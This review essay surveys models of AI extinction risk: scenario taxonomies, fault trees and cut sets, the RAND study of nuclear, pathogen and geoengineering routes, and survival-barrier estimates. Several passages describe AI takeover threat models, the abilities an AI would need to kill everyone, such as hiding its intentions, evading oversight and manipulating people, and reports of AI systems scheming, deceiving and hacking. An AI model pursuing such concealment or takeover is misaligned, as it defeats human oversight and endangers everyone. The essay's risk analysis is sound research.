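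Sotala's table of alternatives has five headings: the AI's level of advantage, how capable it must be before it turns against people, the source of its power, how it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. Counting only the broad options, and treating the second heading as low or high, the table gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations. He sketches four, one of which is the standard takeover. In another, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI systems until they depend on them. In the third, many weak AIs rebel early and do enormous damage before people contain them. In the fourth, an AI adviser helps its company dominate the world.

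Some of the 96 combinations make little sense, and others could happen one after another in the same future, so they can't be added together as 96 separate risks. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, had already pointed out that an AI which gained power gradually might later find a way to become much more powerful. The four sketches stop at domination, dependence or large-scale damage, and none explicitly ends with everyone dead. Sotala makes a good case that many routes lead to catastrophe, but not that they lead to extinction.

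### A map of the disagreements

A fault tree is awkward when experts disagree about its structure, as they did over Barrett and Baum's "AND/OR?" gates. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project mapped the disagreements instead. David Manheim introduced a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021). According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project extends Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main cruxes, the sub-questions whose answers would change someone's overall view.

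Each node in the map is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change your probability for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI. It then covers the ways people might build high-level machine intelligence, how quickly its abilities might grow, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, and how much safety research could help. It ends with failures in which either one AI or a coalition of AIs gains a decisive advantage, or people gradually lose control without any AI gaining one.

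For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. The answer affects whether it would try to improve itself or design a successor, which affects how fast its abilities might grow and how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who changes their mind about the first question should therefore revise several later estimates too. A list of routes with a probability for each would not show this connection.

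The project built an initial version of software that can take probability estimates, and it planned to collect them from experts, but its main contribution so far is the map. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter from the follow-up project AMTAIR, cites MTAIR's limitations as a reason to automate the work.

MTAIR, Sotala, and Barrett and Baum all drew on routes and arguments that others had already described. This makes their models informative about mechanisms, but none of them will include a route that nobody has described. Readers are unlikely to notice the omission, judging by psychology experiments that used fault trees with missing branches.

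### Dividing every case by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to avoid gaps by starting from all possible cases. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. For any omnicide involving AI, they first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. This gives five classes, which they call exhaustive. A case that fits more than one class goes into the first one it fits in the table below.

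If almost everyone dies, the deaths count as intentional even if the intent was narrower, such as to defeat one enemy in a war. The law treats a murderer's unplanned victims in much the same way. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each class with a story.

| Whose intent to kill? | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Machines take over work and politics, and farming gives way to infrastructure for machines | Most of the remaining humans |
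| A state's | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack until there is a world war | Almost everyone |
| An institution's | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one releases a weapon of mass destruction | Most people |
| An individual's or small group's | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Most people or everyone |
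| The AI's | AI systems win a war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use the survivors as raw material | Everyone |

Some of the stories have early dates, with humanoid robots becoming common from 2027, but the classes don't depend on the dates. The stories are most useful as answers to people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They show that the danger doesn't require a hostile machine, and that very different people might have to act to prevent it. Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely any of the stories is.

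Only the AI story clearly ends in extinction, since the others leave survivors or might do so. The taxonomy also excludes infertility and falling birth rates, because they don't kill anyone. Critch and Tsimerman are right that human survival requires avoiding all five kinds of omnicide, but avoiding them wouldn't guarantee survival.

### Complete categories, unknown mechanisms

The claim that the classes cover every case is safest for the first question, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did. The second question relies on a list of who can have that intent. A large, leaderless movement is not a state, an institution or a small group, so an analyst would have to stretch one of those classes to include it.

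Deciding where a case belongs can also be hard. In the story without intent, machines kill human protesters as pests, while in the AI story they use people as raw material. Both end with a machine economy that has no use for humans. Critch and Tsimerman call the first unintentional because nobody has the goal of killing humanity, but a reader could reasonably put it with the second. The order of the classes also affects where a case goes. If an AI tricked two states into a war that killed almost everyone, the case would count as omnicide by states, and the label would leave out the AI's part.

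Even a perfect set of classes would leave the mechanisms within each class unknown. An engineer could divide all reactor accidents into those that involve human error and those that don't. This division covers every possible accident, but it wouldn't help anyone find a sticking valve. Similarly, "unintentional omnicide" covers every unintended route, including any that nobody has imagined. Critch and Tsimerman describe one unintended route, but that example isn't enough to estimate the probability of the whole class or to know which safeguards would protect against the other routes.

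Barrett and Baum's tree has the same problem on a smaller scale. It includes boxes for other kinds of seed AI, other attempts to make goals safe, and other ways those attempts could fail. Each box makes its part of the tree formally complete, but an analyst assigning a probability to one would be guessing about something unspecified.

Other taxonomies group the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive pressure, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates sudden, decisive events from smaller disruptions that accumulate until they cross critical thresholds. Critch and Tsimerman would classify the war in the table as omnicide by a state, but it could also fall under competitive pressure in the 2023 overview or accumulation in Kasirzadeh's scheme. Each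 label implies a different cause: a government's decision to kill, a race to automate weapons, or a series of escalations that nobody stopped in time.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many such schemes and judged their coverage and categories fairly subjective. Chin also found few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity. In response, Chin described six kinds of risk along seven dimensions, including intent and whether harm follows a direct path or comes from feedback, and drew a pathway for each kind. The pathway for weapons of mass destruction ends with mass injury and loss of life, which is far from extinction. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found a similar gap in public risk scenarios,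 which tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks, and usually don't cover the whole path from hazard to harm.

Broad categories are still useful for checking a more detailed model. For example, comparing Barrett and Baum's tree with the five classes shows that the tree has no route for a war between states whose weapons are automated but not superintelligent. An analyst who noticed this gap could then investigate how such a war might cause extinction, which would take knowledge of weapons and military decisions.

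### Two routes with a shared cause

Once analysts have a set of routes, they need to know which events the routes have in common. Suppose that extinction can happen in two ways, with probabilities invented for illustration:

- A: people lose control of a powerful AI system (0.2).
- B: the system attacks people and kills everyone (0.3).
- C: the system takes the resources people need to live, and everyone dies (0.4).

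The top event happens if A and B are both true, or if A and C are. Assume A, B and C are independent, with B and C describing what the system would do if it were out of control. The first route then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the second 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

The two routes are not independent, because both need A. In the 80% of cases where people keep control, neither can happen. In the other 20%, the chance that at least one of B and C is true is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%, so the total is 0.2 × 0.58 = 11.6%. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − (0.94 × 0.92) = 13.5%, which is too high.

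Assuming independence made the total too high here because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. The same assumption leads to an underestimate of the chance that the conditions for both routes hold at once. Multiplying 6% by 8% gives about 0.5%, but the true figure is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%, five times as high. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence.

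Engineers find shared causes by listing a tree's minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them would make it insufficient. Here the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. The group {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because A and B are already enough. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, describe this analysis as a main way of using fault trees to find out what can go wrong.

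To prevent the top event, people have to block at least one event in every minimal cut set. A is in both sets, so blocking it closes both routes and reduces the total to zero. Blocking only B leaves the second route at 8%, and blocking only C leaves the first at 6%, so people who can't block A would have to block both. Halving the probability of A halves the total to 5.8%, while halving B reduces it to 9.8% and halving C to 8.8%. If all three events are equally hard to reduce, A is the best target, even though it is already the least likely.

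This conclusion depends on the list of routes being complete. If the analyst missed an independent third route with a 5% probability, in which people use an AI system they fully control to kill everyone, blocking A would leave a risk of 5% instead of zero. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue, without using numbers, that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route, but that a claim about the overall risk also requires checking the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

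In Barrett and Baum's tree, every route includes the creation of a seed AI, so preventing that would block them all. It would not stop the war between states that Critch and Tsimerman describe, which needs only automated weapons and leaders unwilling to back down.

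## Starting from the means of killing: the RAND study of 2025

Barrett and Baum's tree, Sotala's combinations and most of Critch and Tsimerman's stories stop before the last person dies. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked from the other end. He and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon took three means of killing on a huge scale and asked whether an AI could use any of them to leave nobody alive. RAND is an American research organisation, perhaps best known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. It published the team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described the project for a wider audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

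### A hypothesis to refute

The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. One sound counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would support it only as far as the search had been thorough.

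Vermeer's team narrowed the question in two ways. They counted only the death of every human, so they set aside scenarios that end in the collapse of society. They also asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, not whether one would try. Carlsmith, by contrast, spends much of his report on why AI systems might seek power. People who think no AI would ever attempt extinction and people who think an attempt is almost certain can therefore accept the same findings from Vermeer's team.

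The three cases were nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Each case raises two questions. Could an AI bring the means into use despite the people and safeguards in its way? If it did, would everyone die?

### Nuclear weapons

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes the report at length, lists three ways the team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might take control of the weapons without authorisation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Chan, the team thought AI could not cause a launch "at present" because the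 safeguards are so strict. That could change if governments made AI part of the chain of decisions, or if an AI broke into the systems.

The finding about extinction doesn't depend on those safeguards. If an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, which belong to nine countries, the explosions still wouldn't reach everyone because people live in too many places. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Vermeer writes that even with the worst choice of targets, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. He expects some people would survive the nuclear winter and could rebuild the population.

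The point about farmland supports this conclusion better than the comparison with the dinosaurs. If the fires produced less ash, the darkness and cold should be milder than in that mass extinction, but that doesn't show how much ash people could survive. Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" not cause human extinction.

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* concluded that nuclear war could end humanity by 2100 through famine, although the probability was low, according to UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity*. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) also covered the finding. Vermeer's team had considered nuclear winter too, but still expected survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thought direct extinction unlikely. The commission's worst case would require hunger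 to kill everyone, even in the places farthest from the fighting.

Vermeer's team were most confident about nuclear weapons. They found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with them. Their calculation uses today's stockpile, so it would need redoing if governments built many times more warheads.

### Pathogens

Scientists have no equivalent of a warhead count for disease, but simple arithmetic still shows how much an attacker would have to achieve. The share of people a disease kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. With a world population of 8.3 billion:

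- If it infects everyone and kills 99.99% of them, 830,000 people survive.
- If it infects 99.9% of people and kills all of them, 8.3 million survive.

Vermeer gives the first example, in which "more than 800,000" people survive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 alive, a disease would have to kill 99.99994% of humanity.

Vermeer's team concluded that an attacker probably could design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The remaining obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once people understood that a pandemic might end the species. The AI would then have to infect those communities or kill them by other means, while losing the workers who keep power stations and data centres running. The infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly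 shut down", according to the report as quoted by The Sociable.

Unlike a natural disease, an intelligent attacker might be able to pursue people who hide from infection, so the team couldn't dismiss the pathogen case as they had dismissed nuclear war. They couldn't determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". That verdict is consistent with their hypothesis, but equally consistent with the opposite one, that AI could kill everyone with a pathogen.

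Researchers also disagree about whether an AI could cause such a pandemic. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, who finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a pathogen. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If biology tolerated such mistakes, he argues, designing drugs would be easy. Xing's argument is a reason to think an attack is less likely to work, but it has no bearing on whether isolated groups would survive one that did.

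### Geoengineering

The team's most worrying result concerned the climate. They found that if AI only sped up the warming that people already cause, humanity would survive, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

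Distance protects people from explosions, and isolation can protect them from infection, but neither helps against a change in the whole atmosphere. The difficulty for an AI would be in causing such a change, because it would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and hide its intentions, its actions and their effects from international monitoring. An operation that large would give people many chances to notice it.

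The report calls geoengineering, in this case the release of gases that warm the planet, "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification was only potential because the hypothesis concerned AI, and the team found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing the warming. They were fairly sure that releasing the gases would kill everyone, but unsure whether an AI could get them made. In the nuclear case, they could imagine an AI contributing to a war, but not the war killing everyone.

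### Four capabilities to watch for

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

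Vermeer's team listed the objective because they thought none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Each one takes a long series of deliberate steps against resistance. An AI needs the fourth capability because the last steps come after society has started to collapse, when nobody is left to repair its machines.

An AI that lacked any one of the four capabilities would fail, according to Vermeer, so they sit under an AND gate. This makes them useful indicators, because people can look for each one separately, long before a catastrophe, and keeping an AI from acquiring any one of them would block all three scenarios. Some are easier to observe than others. An objective may be hidden inside a system, and an AI that is good at concealment will also be good at hiding that skill. Inspectors could, at least in principle, check whether a government has connected AI to its weapons. An economy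 in which robots run the mines, factories and power stations would be very hard to hide. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers have already seen AI systems scheme and deceive.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly lists what AI would have to get much better at: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. It leaves out operating without human maintainers, which an AI would have to do if it killed everyone, though it might take control while still relying on human labour.

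The four capabilities are less useful as warning signs of deliberate misuse. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* divides the scenarios people worry about into loss of control and human misuse. When someone uses AI to attack humanity, that person supplies the objective and can do much of the physical work, so the AI may only have to supply knowledge. An AI with none of these capabilities could still make such an attack more dangerous. But a human attacker would have the same trouble reaching isolated survivors as an AI would.

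The list also comes from three cases that resemble weapons. Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide would lack the first capability. Vermeer's team required that capability in the geoengineering case because an AI would have to hide its work from people who would otherwise stop it. If people had already lost the power to stop the AI, it could ruin the climate as a side effect of something else.

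### The case for starting with physical limits

There is little evidence about what a superintelligent AI would want, because no one has observed one. But an AI of any intelligence would face the same physical limits. It could launch only the warheads that exist, and it would need electricity. Someone who doubts Vermeer's conclusions can look up the area of the world's farmland, work out how much of it 12,000 warheads could contaminate, and point out any error without first agreeing with him about AI.

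Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. Vermeer's team met that standard better than most people in the debate. They stated a claim and said what would refute it. Although they had started out sceptical about the danger, they then reported a case that might refute their claim.

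Physical limits also suggest precautions that work against human attackers as well as AI, regardless of the AI's goals. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. He also recommends research on AI safety, which he thinks is worthwhile even for those who doubt the extinction risk, because it reduces smaller, more certain harms too.

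Only part of the study has this advantage, though. The heating effect of a gas is a fact of physics, but the number of warheads depends on present policy, which governments can change. The pathogen case depends on predictions about behaviour, namely how quickly frightened people would isolate themselves and how well an AI could find them. This helps explain why the team was least able to reach a verdict on that case.

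### Why only three means?

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team had given no reason why an advanced AI would keep to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In its view, Vermeer and his colleagues had tried to predict what something far smarter than they are would do. Vermeer himself mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use new technology such as nanotechnology, which was not one of his cases.

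The Observatory's description of the method isn't quite fair. The team predicted nothing about an AI's goals, and their point about scattered populations applies to any weapon that has to reach people one place at a time. But they did choose which weapons to examine, and examining three can't establish their hypothesis that nobody can describe *any* scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat. Barrett and Baum's boxes for "other" causes have the same problem.

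One reader of the Observatory's post replied that even a rogue AI would have only limited tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy the team had missed. Another pointed out that RAND had limited the scope deliberately. The request for an example is reasonable, because if critics can always appeal to a means that nobody has thought of, no research could count against them. But people in 1900 couldn't have named nuclear weapons as a threat, and they would have been wrong to conclude that no such weapon was possible. The possibility of an unnamed means should therefore raise the estimated risk, though nobody can calculate how much, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to guard against.

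The objection weakens Vermeer's claim that killing everyone would be very hard, but not his concession that it might be possible. A fourth means might add another way for everyone to die, but it couldn't make the geoengineering scenario any safer.

The Observatory also objected that an AI could take control first and kill people later by any means it liked, which changes the question from killing to control. It further objected to the team's view that an attack with pathogens would require capable robots, since an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. According to The Sociable's summary, the report allows for either human assistance or robots, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. People could help start a pandemic, but fewer would be available as it went on, so the AI would need robots to finish it.

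The Observatory agreed with RAND on one point, praising the report for concentrating on what AI can do rather than on whether its goals are safe, since a sufficiently capable system would be dangerous through either its own goals or its users' goals. It disagreed strongly with the team's advice against halting AI development. Vermeer argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgement about how much risk the benefits are worth, which calculations about ash or farmland can't settle.

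### Using several means together

A harder problem for the team's verdicts is that, as the team itself wrote, a capable attacker might realistically use "multiple methods together". For example, a pathogen wouldn't have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also struck the surviving population centres in another way.

How much difference this makes depends on who survives. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two means would by itself leave 1% of humanity alive, or 83 million people.

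- If surviving one has nothing to do with surviving the other, 0.01 × 0.01 × 8.3 billion gives 830,000 survivors.
- If the same remote communities survive both, there are still 83 million.
- If the attacker can find the survivors of the first and aim the second at them, there may be none.

In all three cases, each means judged alone would be terrible but fall far short of extinction. To judge the combination, a reader also needs to know how the two sets of survivors overlap.

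However, an attacker who needs two means has to obtain both, keep both secret, and make sure that using one doesn't wreck the systems that deliver the other. If an AI had a 10% chance of gaining each and the two were independent, its chance of gaining both would be 1%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an AI clever enough to deceive its way into one set of systems may well manage it with another, and the chance of gaining both could then be as high as 10%.

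The team also noted that a population that survived the attack and was large enough to recover would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could remain high for a long time. If extinction did follow, perhaps centuries later, the time limit set by the analyst would determine whether it counted as caused by AI.

### The study in the debate of September 2026

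Sixteen months after RAND published the report, extinction by AI became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the probability of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Earlier that summer, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI had hacked into another company.

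Neither statement explained how everyone would die, and Coxon admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Journalists tried to supply some. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, written for the American magazine *The Nation*, Klare (2026) tried to map the pathways to extinction. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, told Scripps News that he meant literally everyone, down to "the last human drawing the last breath", and suggested that a self-improving AI might create new organisms in an automated laboratory. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reported two views from *MIT Technology Review*. One contributor saw no realistic path to extinction from present-day AI's abilities, while another was more cautious.

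The RAND study was useful to Ortutay and Chan because it was about means of killing. Their Associated Press story drew on it for nuclear war and biological weapons. They reported that the team expected people, rather than an autonomous AI, to oversee and carry out an attack with a pathogen. They then described a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI turns the Earth into paper clip factories. They also described a takeover of the internet, which they said might not end humanity. They didn't mention geoengineering, the one case that the team thought might refute its hypothesis.

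A week later, in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a columnist used the study to argue that the panic was misplaced. The columnist wrote that Vermeer's team acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. This is a fair summary of the nuclear case but a poor one of the other two. The columnist also wrote that all three threats require human action, and quoted the report on the constraints facing "an actor". In Vermeer's account, that actor is an AI, which might need to trick people into helping. Needing human help is a real obstacle for an AI, but it doesn't mean that only humans are dangerous.

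The study can't refute Hubinger's figure, because Vermeer's team judged what was possible without estimating how probable it was. Vermeer regards such forecasts as "prophecies". Someone who accepted all three verdicts could still believe in a risk of 10%, for instance because they expected an AI to combine several means or find a new one. They would then have to explain how that AI deals with the communities that have cut themselves off.

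## Starting from survival: the barriers that would all have to fail

Vermeer's team asked whether anyone would survive an attack. Analysts can also start much earlier and ask which barriers could save humanity at any stage, and how each might fail. A barrier is anything that would stop a route to extinction if it held, so extinction requires every barrier on some route to fail.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a two-premise argument. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and each could be false in two main ways:

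- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that does aim to destroy humanity.

A reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that this approach reverses the usual debate, which assumes survival and looks for ways it could end. The reversal may change people's estimates, but it also makes sceptics say which barrier they are counting on.

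Cappelen and colleagues define destruction to include extinction, but also a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI governs but leaves people largely free in their private lives. They do not specify how the destruction would happen.

### Four ways to survive

One argument for a technical plateau is that larger language models will never learn to plan, and another is that developers will run out of human training data. Cappelen and colleagues think these problems matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years, the period they consider. AI systems could also help to improve AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might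 be dangerous enough to threaten human survival.

A ban would have to last for thousands of years too. If it allowed current systems but nothing more powerful, people would argue about where the line was. Outlawing machine learning altogether would be clearer but far more drastic. Governments might instead control the specialised chips used to train large models, because those chips are scarce and hard to make. Any ban would face resistance because people don't agree that AI is so dangerous, AI is very profitable, and any country that stopped would leave the rewards to its rivals.

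An accident might change people's minds. Small accidents are likely but easy to dismiss, while one that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban but is much less likely. People would also have to blame AI for the accident and believe that no simple fix would prevent another. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and none of their examples of learning from accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

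Alignment requires only that an AI system have no reason to destroy people. The system doesn't have to care about them, and might want only to study mathematics or leave for space. But companies want AI workers that promote the company's interests against those of other people. AI systems also need energy and materials that people want, and they might resist being controlled. If developers built systems that left for space, they would keep building new ones until they had some they could use.

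Conflicting interests don't always end in destruction, since hostile states often deter each other. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems far more powerful than they are. They add that over thousands of years, states too might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

Oversight depends on things that sometimes fail, such as human supervisors, lie detectors for AI and shutdown switches, and small risks accumulate over time. With a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999^1000). A 95% chance would require a yearly risk of about 0.005%. AI might help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to sometimes outpace the safeguards. They also expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones.

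The calculation assumes that each year's risk is independent. If people are mainly unsure whether a method of oversight works at all, every safe year is some evidence that it does, and the total risk grows more slowly. The long period also makes all four barriers look weak. For example, a ban that lasted 200 years would count as a failure, even though it would be a complete success if the question were about this century.

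### From four barriers to one number

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the probabilities that each of the four barriers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6%. They work out five cases, in which the percentage for each barrier is the chance that it holds.

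| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, but the optimist's 99.99% chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's 34%. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each barrier a 5% to 25% chance of holding. They put that person's probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

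The main conclusion Cappelen and colleagues draw is that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose you give the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, you would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases. They think this takes a lot of confidence, given the difficulties they raise.

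The 5% depends heavily on the inputs, though. If the moderate optimist raises each answer from 50% to 53%, the total falls below 5%. At 70% each, which is still less confident than the strong optimist, the total is 0.8%. The difficulties are good reasons to reject 90% for every barrier, but they don't show whether 50% or 70% is closer to the truth.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be barriers beyond their four, and a fifth with a 50% chance of holding would halve the 6.25% total. Overlooking a barrier makes the risk estimate too high, whereas overlooking a route to extinction makes it too low. For extinction, the list clearly omits the difficulty of killing people who live in remote places.

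### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, give survivors a layer of their own. They divide humanity's defences into three:

- **Prevention** keeps a catastrophe from starting.
- **Response** keeps it from becoming global.
- **Resilience** keeps a global catastrophe from leading to extinction.

Resilience comes partly from geography and habit, since some people spend months without outside contact or have several years' food in store. For any particular risk, the probability of extinction is

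p = c × g × e

This is the chain rule with three factors. Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes human extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the formula to decide which defence to improve. With invented values of 20% for c, 50% for g and 10% for e, the risk of extinction is 1%. Halving any of the three halves the risk, but cutting one by five percentage points lowers the risk to 0.75% for c, 0.9% for g, and 0.5% for e. They therefore recommend asking which probability a given budget can halve the most times. A probability near 100% is usually a poor choice. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, little can keep the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids or store food.

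With enough money, they would strengthen all three layers, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. With a small budget, it may be better to concentrate on one.

Their AI example is a system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the danger. Response is difficult because the system gains so much power in a single step. Resilience is weaker than against an asteroid because the system can anticipate survivors' plans, much as in Vermeer's pathogen case. If e is close to 100% for this reason, the halving rule favours spending on prevention and response.

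The formula doesn't include how strengthening one layer affects another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. One event can also weaken several defences. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that taxiing was no longer kept separate from take-off as usual. Similarly, a regional war that kills nobody outside the region could damage the cooperation that all three layers need.

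A more detailed classification can help find these shared weaknesses. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts scenarios by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 critical systems in the paper. If an AI accident and a volcanic eruption would both ruin harvests, a food reserve helps with both.

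Scenarios that look alike in such a classification may still need different policies. Natural and engineered pandemics can damage the same systems and spread in the same way, but only engineered ones can be prevented by stopping the people who make them. Avin and colleagues consider events that would kill a large part of humanity, so their scheme is less helpful for understanding what happens to the last survivors.

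### Different routes, different barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki give an illustrative sequence of six barriers that could fail before an existential outcome: technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. The last covers what people can still save or rebuild after the others fail, though they would have to prepare for it in advance. The sequence combines the concerns of the two earlier models, since Cappelen and colleagues concentrate on stopping dangerous AI, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider what happens after a disaster.

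The sequence of barriers doesn't fit every route to extinction. When someone uses AI to attack people, the system may be doing exactly what its user intends, so giving that user better control over its goals wouldn't help. In gradual disempowerment, there may be no emergency to prompt intervention, and the barrier that matters is people's ability to take back the decisions they have handed over.

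This is why Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to calculate risk by multiplying universal factors such as capability, autonomy and access. If an analyst scored AI systems from 0 to 1 on each factor and multiplied the scores, a system that only answered questions would score 0 for autonomy, and therefore 0 for risk, even if its answers helped someone plan a massacre. The chain rule avoids this because it multiplies the probabilities of events on one specified route. An autonomy score describes a system, and it matters more on some routes than on others.

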